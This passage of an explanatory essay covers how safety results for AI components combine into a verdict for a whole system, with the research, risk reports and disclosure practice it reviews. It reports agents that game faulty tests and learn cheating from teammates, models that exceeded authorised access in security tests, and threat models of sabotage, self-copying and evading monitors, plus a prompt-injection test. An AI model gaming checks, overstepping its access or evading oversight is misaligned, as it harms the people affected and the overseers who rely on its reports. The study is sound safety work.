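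*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI. (AUC stands for area under the curve, which researchers used to score the bug-prediction models.) The paper classes a model's results on safety, alignment and robustness tests as results for a component. It argues that such results are necessary but can't establish safety on their own, even if a single large model performs nearly all of the system's functions. One of its cases is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than a year.

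These cases show that accidents can happen without a broken part, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because investigators study systems that crashed and not the many that worked. Leveson also accepts that broken parts cause accidents, and wants to add to the traditional methods rather than discard them.

### Two safe agents and one forbidden outcome

Spera (2026) turns part of this argument into a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A property is compositional if it holds for the whole whenever it holds for every part. Being made of steel is compositional, since a machine built only from steel parts is a steel machine. Weighing less than a kilogram is not compositional, since parts that each weigh less than a kilogram can weigh more than that together.

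Spera describes an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules, each of which states that certain capabilities together make another one available. The smallest case has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together give f

The third capability, f, is the forbidden outcome. At the homework company, u₁ might be looking up pupils' marks, u₂ posting on a public page, and f publishing a pupil's private marks. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂.

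To find out what an agent can reach, one starts with the capabilities it has, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Spera calls the final set the closure, written cl:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither agent can reach f alone, so each passes a safety check. Together they can reach it, which proves that combining safe agents can produce an unsafe system in this model.

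The proof depends on rules that require more than one capability at once. If every rule needed only one, a forbidden outcome would trace back, step by step, to a single starting capability. The agent with that capability could have reached the outcome alone, so it would have failed its own check.

The theorem shows that passing every individual check does not guarantee that the combination is safe. Spera says the example is deliberately simple, and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. One example disproves a general guarantee, but it can't show how common the problem is. Spera also analysed 900 records of tasks that used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. But such a step may be harmless, as when a travel agent can issue an itinerary only after booking both the flight and the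 hotel.

The model also covers only what agents could do, not what they are likely to do. In the model, a new capability can only add possibilities, so removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe. This is wrong for safeguards such as the homework company's classifier, because removing it would make the product more dangerous.

Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, also gives a way to check a group of agents. An analyst lists the minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities that lead to a forbidden outcome but would be safe if any one capability were removed. The group is unsafe exactly when its agents' combined capabilities include one of these sets. In the small case the only such set is {u₁, u₂}. Finding all the sets can take impractically long in a large system, but the analyst only has to do it once unless the rules change. The analyst can then use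 lists of two agents' capabilities to determine whether the pair is safe, which separate verdicts of "safe" can't settle.

### How often safe parts combine badly

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a system is unsafe even though every part passes its tests, when nobody is attacking it. A harness is the software around a model, including its stored memory, instructions and tools. Some agents now update their own harness as they learn from earlier tasks, and developers usually check the updates one at a time.

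In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account, though nobody decided he should have it.

The researchers ran an agent with neither of two updates, with each one separately, and with both. They counted a pair of updates only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and neither update had made it less useful. They then looked for a violation that appeared only with both updates, and inspected the agent's actions to confirm that the combination had caused it. They also tested sets of three updates, counting a set only if every smaller combination was safe.

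| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe pairs | Eligible triples | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The rate depends on the tasks. The highest figure is also the least certain, since two failures in 11 pairs are consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 48%. All the tests used one open model, Qwen3-32B, so other models may have different rates. Checking single updates was still worthwhile. Of the 600 pairs built for AgentDojo, 443 were ineligible because the original harness or a single update was already unsafe, or because an update made the agent less useful.

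Add-on skills for agents have the same problem. A skill is a package of instructions and code, often written by a stranger, that lets an agent do something new. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and used a program to list what each could do, such as read files or use the network. Individually, 651 skills were safe under a policy that forbade ten combinations of capabilities. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, the program flagged 22% because the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

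People reviewed a sample of 200 flags. After weighting for how common each combination was, their judgments suggest that only about 18% of flags pointed to a real risk, which is about 4% of all the pairs. A user who installs 20 skills has 190 pairs, so about eight of them would be risky if the skills were chosen at random from the 651.

A risky pair of skills doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Wang and colleagues also gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 17 with no skills. Whether a model agreed depended more on its tendencies than on the installed skills, although the skills determined what the agent could do.

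In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of public skills in an isolated environment and checked for actual harm. They used ordinary task instructions and unmodified skills. When they paired skills at random, harm occurred in 3.1% of cases, which is the better guide to accidents. The rate was 17.0% when they chose skills that complemented each other, which better indicates what someone looking for harmful pairs might find.

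### After one accepted cheat

Combining agents can also change how they behave without giving them any new capability. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Its instructions were not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or dishonestly by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

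Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The record was empty in the first round, but 33% of the agents still cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

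Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may arise because some problems are probably easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely. A further experiment avoided this difficulty by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

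| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |

Rejecting the cheat helped only to a limited extent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that they also learn a working method from any cheat they see, even a rejected one.

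Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna and a planted cheat. The rates may be quite different in other work. The rates also differ greatly between models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

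Spera's check would miss this problem. Every agent could already write the dishonest code, so a list of their capabilities would be the same before and after the first cheat. But a better test of the single agent would have found the problem. The 7% figure is for an agent that has seen nobody else's work. An evaluator could show the same agent a record containing an accepted cheat, without running a whole team. Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models do this.

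### How code checkers handle combinations

Software engineers face the same difficulty, since two correct functions can crash when one calls the other. They have a partial solution, which Facebook's analysers use. Infer, the program whose warnings developers ignored until they arrived during code review, found this fault in OpenSSL, a widely used library for secure internet connections:

```
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
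i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The first line calls a function to get a time and stores the result as revtm. The second line reads the length of that result. But the function sometimes returns null, meaning no result, and the program crashes when it tries to read the length. Each line looks reasonable, and someone who read only these two would have no reason to expect a null. The null comes from another function several calls further down, and the full path to the crash has 61 steps.

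Infer analyses each function instead of following every such path from beginning to end. It writes a summary of what the function needs from its caller and what it may return. The summary of X509_gmtime_adj includes null as a possible result. When Infer reaches the code that calls the function, it checks the summary against the next line, which needs a real value, and reports the conflict. OpenSSL's developers fixed this fault and the 14 others that the Infer team reported.

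This is called compositional analysis, because the result for the whole program comes from the results for its parts and a method of combining them. It also scales well. When a developer changes one function, the analyser doesn't have to analyse all the others again. Zoncolan, Facebook's security analyser, works in a similar way and checks more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes.

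So the theorem and the code checkers don't conflict. A summary of a function's possible results can show what will happen when another function calls it, but the fact that it passed its tests can't. Results for separate parts of an AI system might likewise support a conclusion about the whole if they included this kind of information.

### What an AI component's summary would need

The easiest item to include would be what the component can do, such as which files it can read and which tools it can use. Ordinary software can enforce these limits. If the homework company's writer agent has no access to email, it can't send any, whatever text it receives. This guarantee covers every possible input, much like those in Infer's summaries, and Spera's check could use it.

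A list of capabilities is hard to get right. When Wang and colleagues had a language model label 50 skills independently, its labels agreed with their program's not much better than chance. A cautious check also forbids many harmless combinations, as the false alarms in the same study show.

A summary would also have to give failure rates in a form that others can combine. In the earlier homework-helper example, the classifier alone let through 2,000 of 10,000 harmful requests, and the model alone answered 900. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both safeguards together would allow 180 harmful answers (0.20 × 0.09 × 10,000), but the actual number was 100. The prediction would be right only if the model were as likely to answer the requests that got past the classifier as the ones that didn't. From the separate results alone, the total could be anything from zero, if no request got past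 both safeguards, to 900, if the classifier let through every request the model answered.

The upper limit of 900 is still useful, but it holds only if the classifier doesn't change anything else about how a request is handled. In Anthropic's coding test, the cyber classifier sent blocked requests to an older model that was easier to attack. A summary of that classifier would have to include where blocked requests go as well as how many there are.

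The hardest item is how a component's behaviour depends on what the others send it. Infer can determine from the code that a function may return null, and anyone can recognise a null. A language model accepts any text, its reply can depend on all of that text, and people disagree about which replies are harmful. Researchers can't yet calculate the range of possible replies from the weights, so they have to test a sample of inputs, which may leave out the ones that matter. The model that gave misaligned answers only after a particular trigger would have had a favourable summary if nobody had tried the trigger. Similarly, "cheats 7% of the time" was an accurate summary of Vaid's agents until they saw a teammate's work.

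Nobody yet has a summary that covers such open-ended behaviour. A developer can guarantee which tools a model has and estimate how it behaves in situations like those in the tests, but can't list everything it might do in response to another agent. Even Infer's summaries each describe only the behaviour that matters for particular kinds of fault. A summary limited to one AI risk, such as private data leaving the system, may be more realistic than one for safety in general.

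### Testing the places where parts meet

Until such summaries exist, a company can test the points where one part hands something to another. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) proposes treating the path between skills, rather than the single skill, as the unit of risk. At each handover, a tester would check whether the receiving part treats data as an instruction or advice as permission. In the homework company's system of four agents, one test could check that the writer treats a web page from the searcher as information, even if the page contains commands. Another could check that the writer doesn't take a suggestion from the planner as the user's consent.

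Four agents have 12 possible handovers, counting each direction separately, but a system that runs them in a fixed order might use only three. Those three would be easy to test, though the tests wouldn't find every problem. Zhang and colleagues found 18 triples that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe.

The company therefore also has to test the assembled system, but it can't try every combination. Suppose a harness has three kinds of component with ten stored items each. There are 300 pairs of items from different components (3 × 10 × 10) and 1,000 triples (10 × 10 × 10). Adding one more item creates 120 new combinations (20 pairs and 100 triples). An ordinary test may also miss a dangerous combination because the task never uses those items together.

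Zhang and colleagues address this by checking combinations while the agent is working. Their monitor keeps a map of which items might interact dangerously. When a task brings such items together, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each of the three benchmarks, and the monitor checked only 20% to 34% of the actions. But it uses a language model to identify the interactions for the map, so it may miss any that the model fails to detect.

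Someone also has to be responsible for each interaction. In Vaid's experiments, the agents interacted through a shared record, and the most promising repairs were changes to that record. Vaid recommends using hidden tests to decide which code the system accepts, and delivering any warning before that decision. When an honest agent warned its teammates about a cheat that had no label, 20% of them cheated, but the same warning left the rate at 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. None of the agents' developers could make these changes by working on their own agent, so someone has to be responsible for the record.

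Inside one company, a manager can assign that responsibility. The homework company could make the writer's team responsible for whatever the writer accepts from the searcher, and have one engineer test all four agents together after any change. This gets harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In a shared system, the organisations can agree on who is responsible for each interaction. On the open internet, the homework company can restrict what its own agents accept and do, but it may find a dangerous interaction that nobody has the authority to fix.

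## Who needs the overall result, and how can one report serve every reader?

A company releases a whole product, including any interactions between its parts that nobody has tested, so whoever approves the release needs a judgement about the whole, however good the separate results are. Engineers, customers and regulators make other decisions and need other details. One report can serve them all if each reader can start at the level of detail they need and trace the overall verdict back to the tests behind it.

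### What each reader can decide

Engineers use results to decide what to change next. A team working on a classifier needs the classifier's error rates, the requests it misclassified and the version tested, preferably soon after the latest change. The overall score is useful to the team mainly for showing when an improvement to the classifier has made something else worse.

The people who approve a release can ship the product, delay it, add safeguards or limit who may use it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI couldn't withhold only the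 deceptive behaviour, so it shelved the whole model because of poor results in one group of tests.

Businesses that build on a model choose a supplier and decide what safeguards to add. The homework company needs results for self-harm, long conversations and users under 18, from a set-up close to its own. It would learn little from a supplier's average over every kind of misuse.

Regulators need the verdict, the evidence for it and a record of serious incidents, because they decide whether a developer has kept its commitments and whether to investigate or penalize it. The public has much less power, though people can complain or press politicians to act. Parents are unlikely to read 30 hazard scores, but they would want to know that the homework helper gives harmful answers to 24% of requests about self-harm. A public summary should therefore include both the verdict and the worst result.

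### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require some reporting from the developers of the most powerful models. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | What the public gets | What the government gets | Level of the result |
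|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regular summaries of the risk from internal use | The model and the single incident |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer and the single incident |
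| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the developer's framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | A full report on each model before it goes on the market, with evaluation results and safeguards | Each severe risk and the model's overall risk |

Of the three sets of rules, the EU Code comes closest to requiring linked levels of reporting. Signatories must judge whether each severe risk is acceptable and whether the total is. They must also explain why they are going ahead and describe the conditions under which their reasons would no longer hold. SB 53 doesn't specify how finely a developer must split its results, and none of the three requires a separate score for each component.

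They also leave out many failures that matter to customers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Code focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one distressed teenager at a time could fall outside both, so a business can't rely on these reports to cover the hazards of its product.

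### One verdict from eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reaches an overall verdict without averaging test scores. It assesses three threats: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report considers eight ways a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation could make a catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself to outside computers.

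The argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. For misalignment that arises by accident, the report separates three kinds and in effect multiplies three quantities for each:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × chance that safeguards fail

The total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic estimates the quantities in words, not numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards fail? |
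|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Little expected harm (Claim 2) | Unlikely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate estimate | Somewhat unlikely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Claim 4 combines this with harm | Little expected harm (Claim 4) | Unlikely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight ways of causing harm cover the danger well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

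Claim 1, which supports much of the rest, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence that Anthropic would notice. Without this claim, a clean record would prove little, because a model that could hide its misbehaviour would have a clean record too.

This dependence matters when someone multiplies the estimates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models can't hide, and that there is a 2% chance of severe misalignment and a 10% chance that safeguards fail. The chance of both is 0.2%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the models can hide, and that if they can, the chance of severe misalignment is 30% and the chance that safeguards fail is 80%. The combined chance becomes 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 1.4%, seven times as high. A reader who checked each claim separately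 could miss this, just as tests of separate components can miss a dangerous interaction.

### Following one claim down

Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Its four sub-claims cover reversible threats from internal use at Anthropic, deliberate underperformance spread across many tasks, irreversible threats from internal use, and use by customers.

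The first of these, Claim 5.1, has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts. Many would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and would then probably act in time. The claim relies on monitoring described in an appendix. Automated monitors examine records of the models' work afterwards, and Anthropic has evaluated how well they do this. Other measures, including isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block requests, can stop an action before it does damage.

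Repeated attempts make a weak monitor much more useful. If a monitor catches 30% of harmful actions and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The chance that it catches a single irreversible act is only 30%, which is presumably why irreversible threats have their own sub-claim. But the misses might not be independent. If the model works somewhere Anthropic doesn't monitor, all ten attempts go unnoticed.

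Engineers can act on the argument at this level. The team that runs the monitors can measure how many planted attempts they catch, and a fall in that number would weaken Claim 5.1, and through it Claim 5 and the verdict. An average of test scores has no such chain of reasons. The argument's weak point is its wording, because "likely" and "somewhat likely" don't show how much worse the monitors could get before Anthropic would have to change its verdict.

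A numbered argument also lets outsiders disagree with one part of it. In October 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4. METR thought the model could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but METR considered it unlikely and didn't think it created a significant risk of sabotage.

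### Why "very low" became "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its February report, then raised it to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond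 the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's argument already assumed that some misalignment existed. The incidents showed how far a model might go to complete an ordinary task, which gave Anthropic more reason to doubt the other estimates. Anthropic was also less confident in Claim 3.2 after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. That claim relies on experiments with models Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave.

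Later findings also raised a question about detection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The missed incident happened during a test, so it doesn't directly contradict Claim 5.1, which concerns internal use. But Anthropic took seven months to notice this intrusion, so it has less reason to assume that it will notice the next one quickly.

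Readers can't tell from the new verdict what to repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this clear by separating a failure of operational security from two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A security team can check which test environments have internet access, and the people who train the model are responsible for the two alignment problems.

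Totals can also leave out details that investigators need. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic which models, dates and kinds of test made up the 141,006 runs in its first search. Three incidents in those runs is a rate of about 0.002%, whereas the British result, nine runs in 43, is 21%. Pooling them would give a rate below 0.01% and hide the British result. The two rates also measure different things, because the first counts intrusions into real systems and the second counts any action beyond the exercise.

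A scale of a few words can also hide changes in risk. In April Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk rose without changing category. In June Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had called alignment risk "low" while the detailed section called it "very low", so people who read only the summary would have had the wrong rating.

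Verdicts can also depend on earlier verdicts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, it based its risk assessment partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company raised its broad rating. If each verdict listed the earlier ones it relied on, a developer could see which verdicts to recheck after such a change.

### Five rules for the same failures

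Test scores are easier to combine than arguments about rare catastrophes, but the rule used to combine them can still hide a serious problem. The homework company's 3,000 prompts produced 30 harmful answers, 24 of them in self-harm, one of its 30 hazard areas. Suppose the other six each fell in a different ordinary area. The table compares this result with one failure in every area, and with a case in which the 24 failures concern copyright instead of self-harm.

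The severity-weighted mean gives each of the five most dangerous areas, including self-harm, five times the weight of each other area. The veto blocks the release if the failure rate is above 5% in any of those five areas. The last rule gives the share of areas with a failure rate of 2% or less.

| Rule | One failure in every area | 24 failures in self-harm | 24 failures in copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
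| Mean failure rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Worst area | 1% | 24% | 24% |
| Severity-weighted mean | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Veto | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Share of areas within the limit | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The unweighted mean does not show that the failures are concentrated in one area. When they concern self-harm, the severity-weighted mean is 2.5%, because (5 × 24 + 6) ÷ 50 = 2.52, where 50 is the sum of the weights. This is higher than for the even spread, but a reader would not guess from it that 24% of self-harm prompts led to failures. When the failures concern copyright, the weighted mean is lower than for the even spread. That may be the right order of severity, but a business worried about copyright could not tell from the weighted mean how often copyright prompts led to failures.

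The share of areas within the limit falls only from 100% to 97%, which still sounds reassuring, and it would still be 97% if the bad area failed on every prompt. Heitlager and colleagues' software rating avoids this by adding a veto to the share, so that any code in the worst band rules out the three best grades.

Only the worst-area rule exposes both uneven cases. But it can't reflect that self-harm matters more than copyright, and the worst of 30 areas can look weak by chance alone.

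A veto suits a decision about release because good results elsewhere can't cancel a dangerous one. The company should choose the critical areas and the failure limit before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to save a launch. The test also needs enough prompts. If the limit is 5%, an area that really fails 6% of the time has a 44% chance of passing a test of 100 prompts. The company could instead require the top of the likely range for the failure rate to be below 5%. With 100 prompts, only a perfect score would then pass, but with 300 the company could allow up to seven failures.

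The company can use a veto to decide on the release, the mean to compare versions on the same test, and the worst area to show readers where to look. It shouldn't blend these three rules into a new index, because that would bring back the problem they are meant to solve.

### From a score to its test

Even with a good roll-up rule, readers may not know where a score came from. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that places every published score in a hierarchy of up to five levels. The levels are a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several of them, a single benchmark, a split of that benchmark (such as algebra within a mathematics test), and a metric, which is the rule for scoring. In the paper's example, the system traces the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to its accuracy on the advanced questions of a benchmark called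 MATH-500, as published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The system also marks missing settings, incomplete documentation, the source of each score and differences that make scores hard to compare. It presents the same data in separate views for researchers and policymakers. Reuel and colleagues based the design on interviews and a review of 52 papers, then applied it to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models.

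For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. Many of these results measure general ability rather than safety, but someone who relies on a single published safety score faces the same difficulty.

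The five levels follow the structure of the test rather than the product, so a reader could trace an overall safety score down to the score for self-harm, but not to the classifier, system prompt or team responsible. For the report to help with repairs, a company would need to add the component, its version and its owner.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the step from test results to a conclusion. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, they wrote a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to report the number of test items, the grading method, the exact model version, the active safeguards and the uncertainty. They also ask developers to connect the results to an overall judgement, state what evidence would prove that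 judgement wrong, and report any notable disagreement and how long reviewers had to interpret the results before release. They point out that the checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could report a poor test well.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would disprove the conclusion. The best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

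Such omissions can change what a result means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer. On a harder version, which required picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

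The three companies were already among the most open, and their reports are more than a year old. The findings therefore show which details developers tend to leave out, but not how today's reports would score. In its guide for evaluators, Canada's ISED asks for much the same information. Together, these proposals cover nearly everything needed to interpret a test, but they give less guidance on who should act on the result.

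### What to publish and what to hold back

Detailed results could help attackers. If a developer announces that its classifier misses requests in a particular language, or that one product runs without the classifier, someone seeking forbidden help knows which language or product to try. The danger depends on how the results are divided. Failure rates by hazard area give limited help to someone who wants to build a weapon, since they won't switch to violating copyright just because the model is weaker there. But they can easily switch products or rewrite the request, so revealing gaps in components and contexts is more sensitive.

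Secrecy also has drawbacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic didn't run the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons on chats with contractors. The company disclosed this in its August risk report, but most news coverage led with the misalignment rating. A test of the classifiers could have shown excellent results throughout those eleven months, but customers and regulators also needed to know where the classifiers were running.

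Announcing the gap while it was open would have been reckless. Once Anthropic had closed it, publication did little to help attackers and gave outsiders a reason to ask about other products. The same sequence would work for many weaknesses. Whoever finds one would immediately tell the owner and give regulators or a trusted reviewer the details, then tell the public after the repair. The company also needs a deadline, because it has less reason to hurry if it can postpone publication indefinitely. If users are in danger before the repair is ready, the company should warn them or withdraw the feature, which it can do without publishing the failed prompts.

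McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar division. Developers would remove sensitive details from the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement. Ordinary software companies already do something like this. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026) tells customers the scope of a security test but not the weaknesses it found, and refers them to an outside assessment of how the company resolves such problems.

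The arrangement depends on what the reviewer sees and may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review, though it made no redactions. METR had better terms for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It received extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything on which METR's findings significantly depended. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. If METR could have published only "agree" or "disagree", it would have had to leave out one of those findings.

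A redaction should at least be visible. Anthropic marked an entire appendix of its February report as redacted, so readers knew something was missing. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

### A one-page report

In this invented example, the homework company could put the main results on one page. The chief executive would read the first few lines, each team would read its own row, and a reviewer could ask for the tests behind any number. The company would publish the verdict and the hazard results, but withhold the row on hidden commands until the writer's team had fixed the fault.

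**Product:** Homework helper, version 12, with classifier 8, system prompt 31 and the rented model's November release.

**Verdict:** Do not release. The failure rate for self-harm is above the 5% limit that the company set before testing.

The verdict would change if the system gave seven or fewer harmful answers to 300 new self-harm requests that the product team has never seen, and no critical area was over its limit.

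**Where the classifier runs:** All pupil accounts, but not yet teachers' preview accounts.

A language model graded every answer. Staff confirmed all 30 answers it marked harmful. They also checked 300 of the others and found none harmful, so up to about 1% of the rest could still be harmful.

| Unit | Owner | Result | Likely range | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole product | Chief executive | 30 harmful answers to 3,000 requests (1.0%) | 0.6–1.4% | Hold the release |
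| Self-harm | Product team | 24 harmful answers to 100 requests (24%) | 17–33% | Rewrite the instructions and route these chats to a counsellor |
| Other 29 hazard areas | Safety staff | 6 harmful answers to 2,900 requests (0.2%), with no more than one in any area | Up to about 5% in any one area | Test the four other critical areas with 300 requests each |
| Classifier | Classifier team | Missed 600 of 3,000 harmful requests (20%) | 19–21% | Retrain on the missed requests, then test on new ones |
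| Rented model | Supplier, through the product team | Answered 30 of the 600 requests that reached it (5%) | 3.5–7% | Send the failures to the supplier |
| Interaction: searcher to writer | Writer's team | Followed hidden commands in 2 of 200 web pages (1%) | 0.3–3.6% | Stop the writer from treating web text as instructions |
| Interaction: all four agents | Integration engineer | No harmful answers in 50 long sessions | Up to about 6% | Run more sessions, including some about self-harm |
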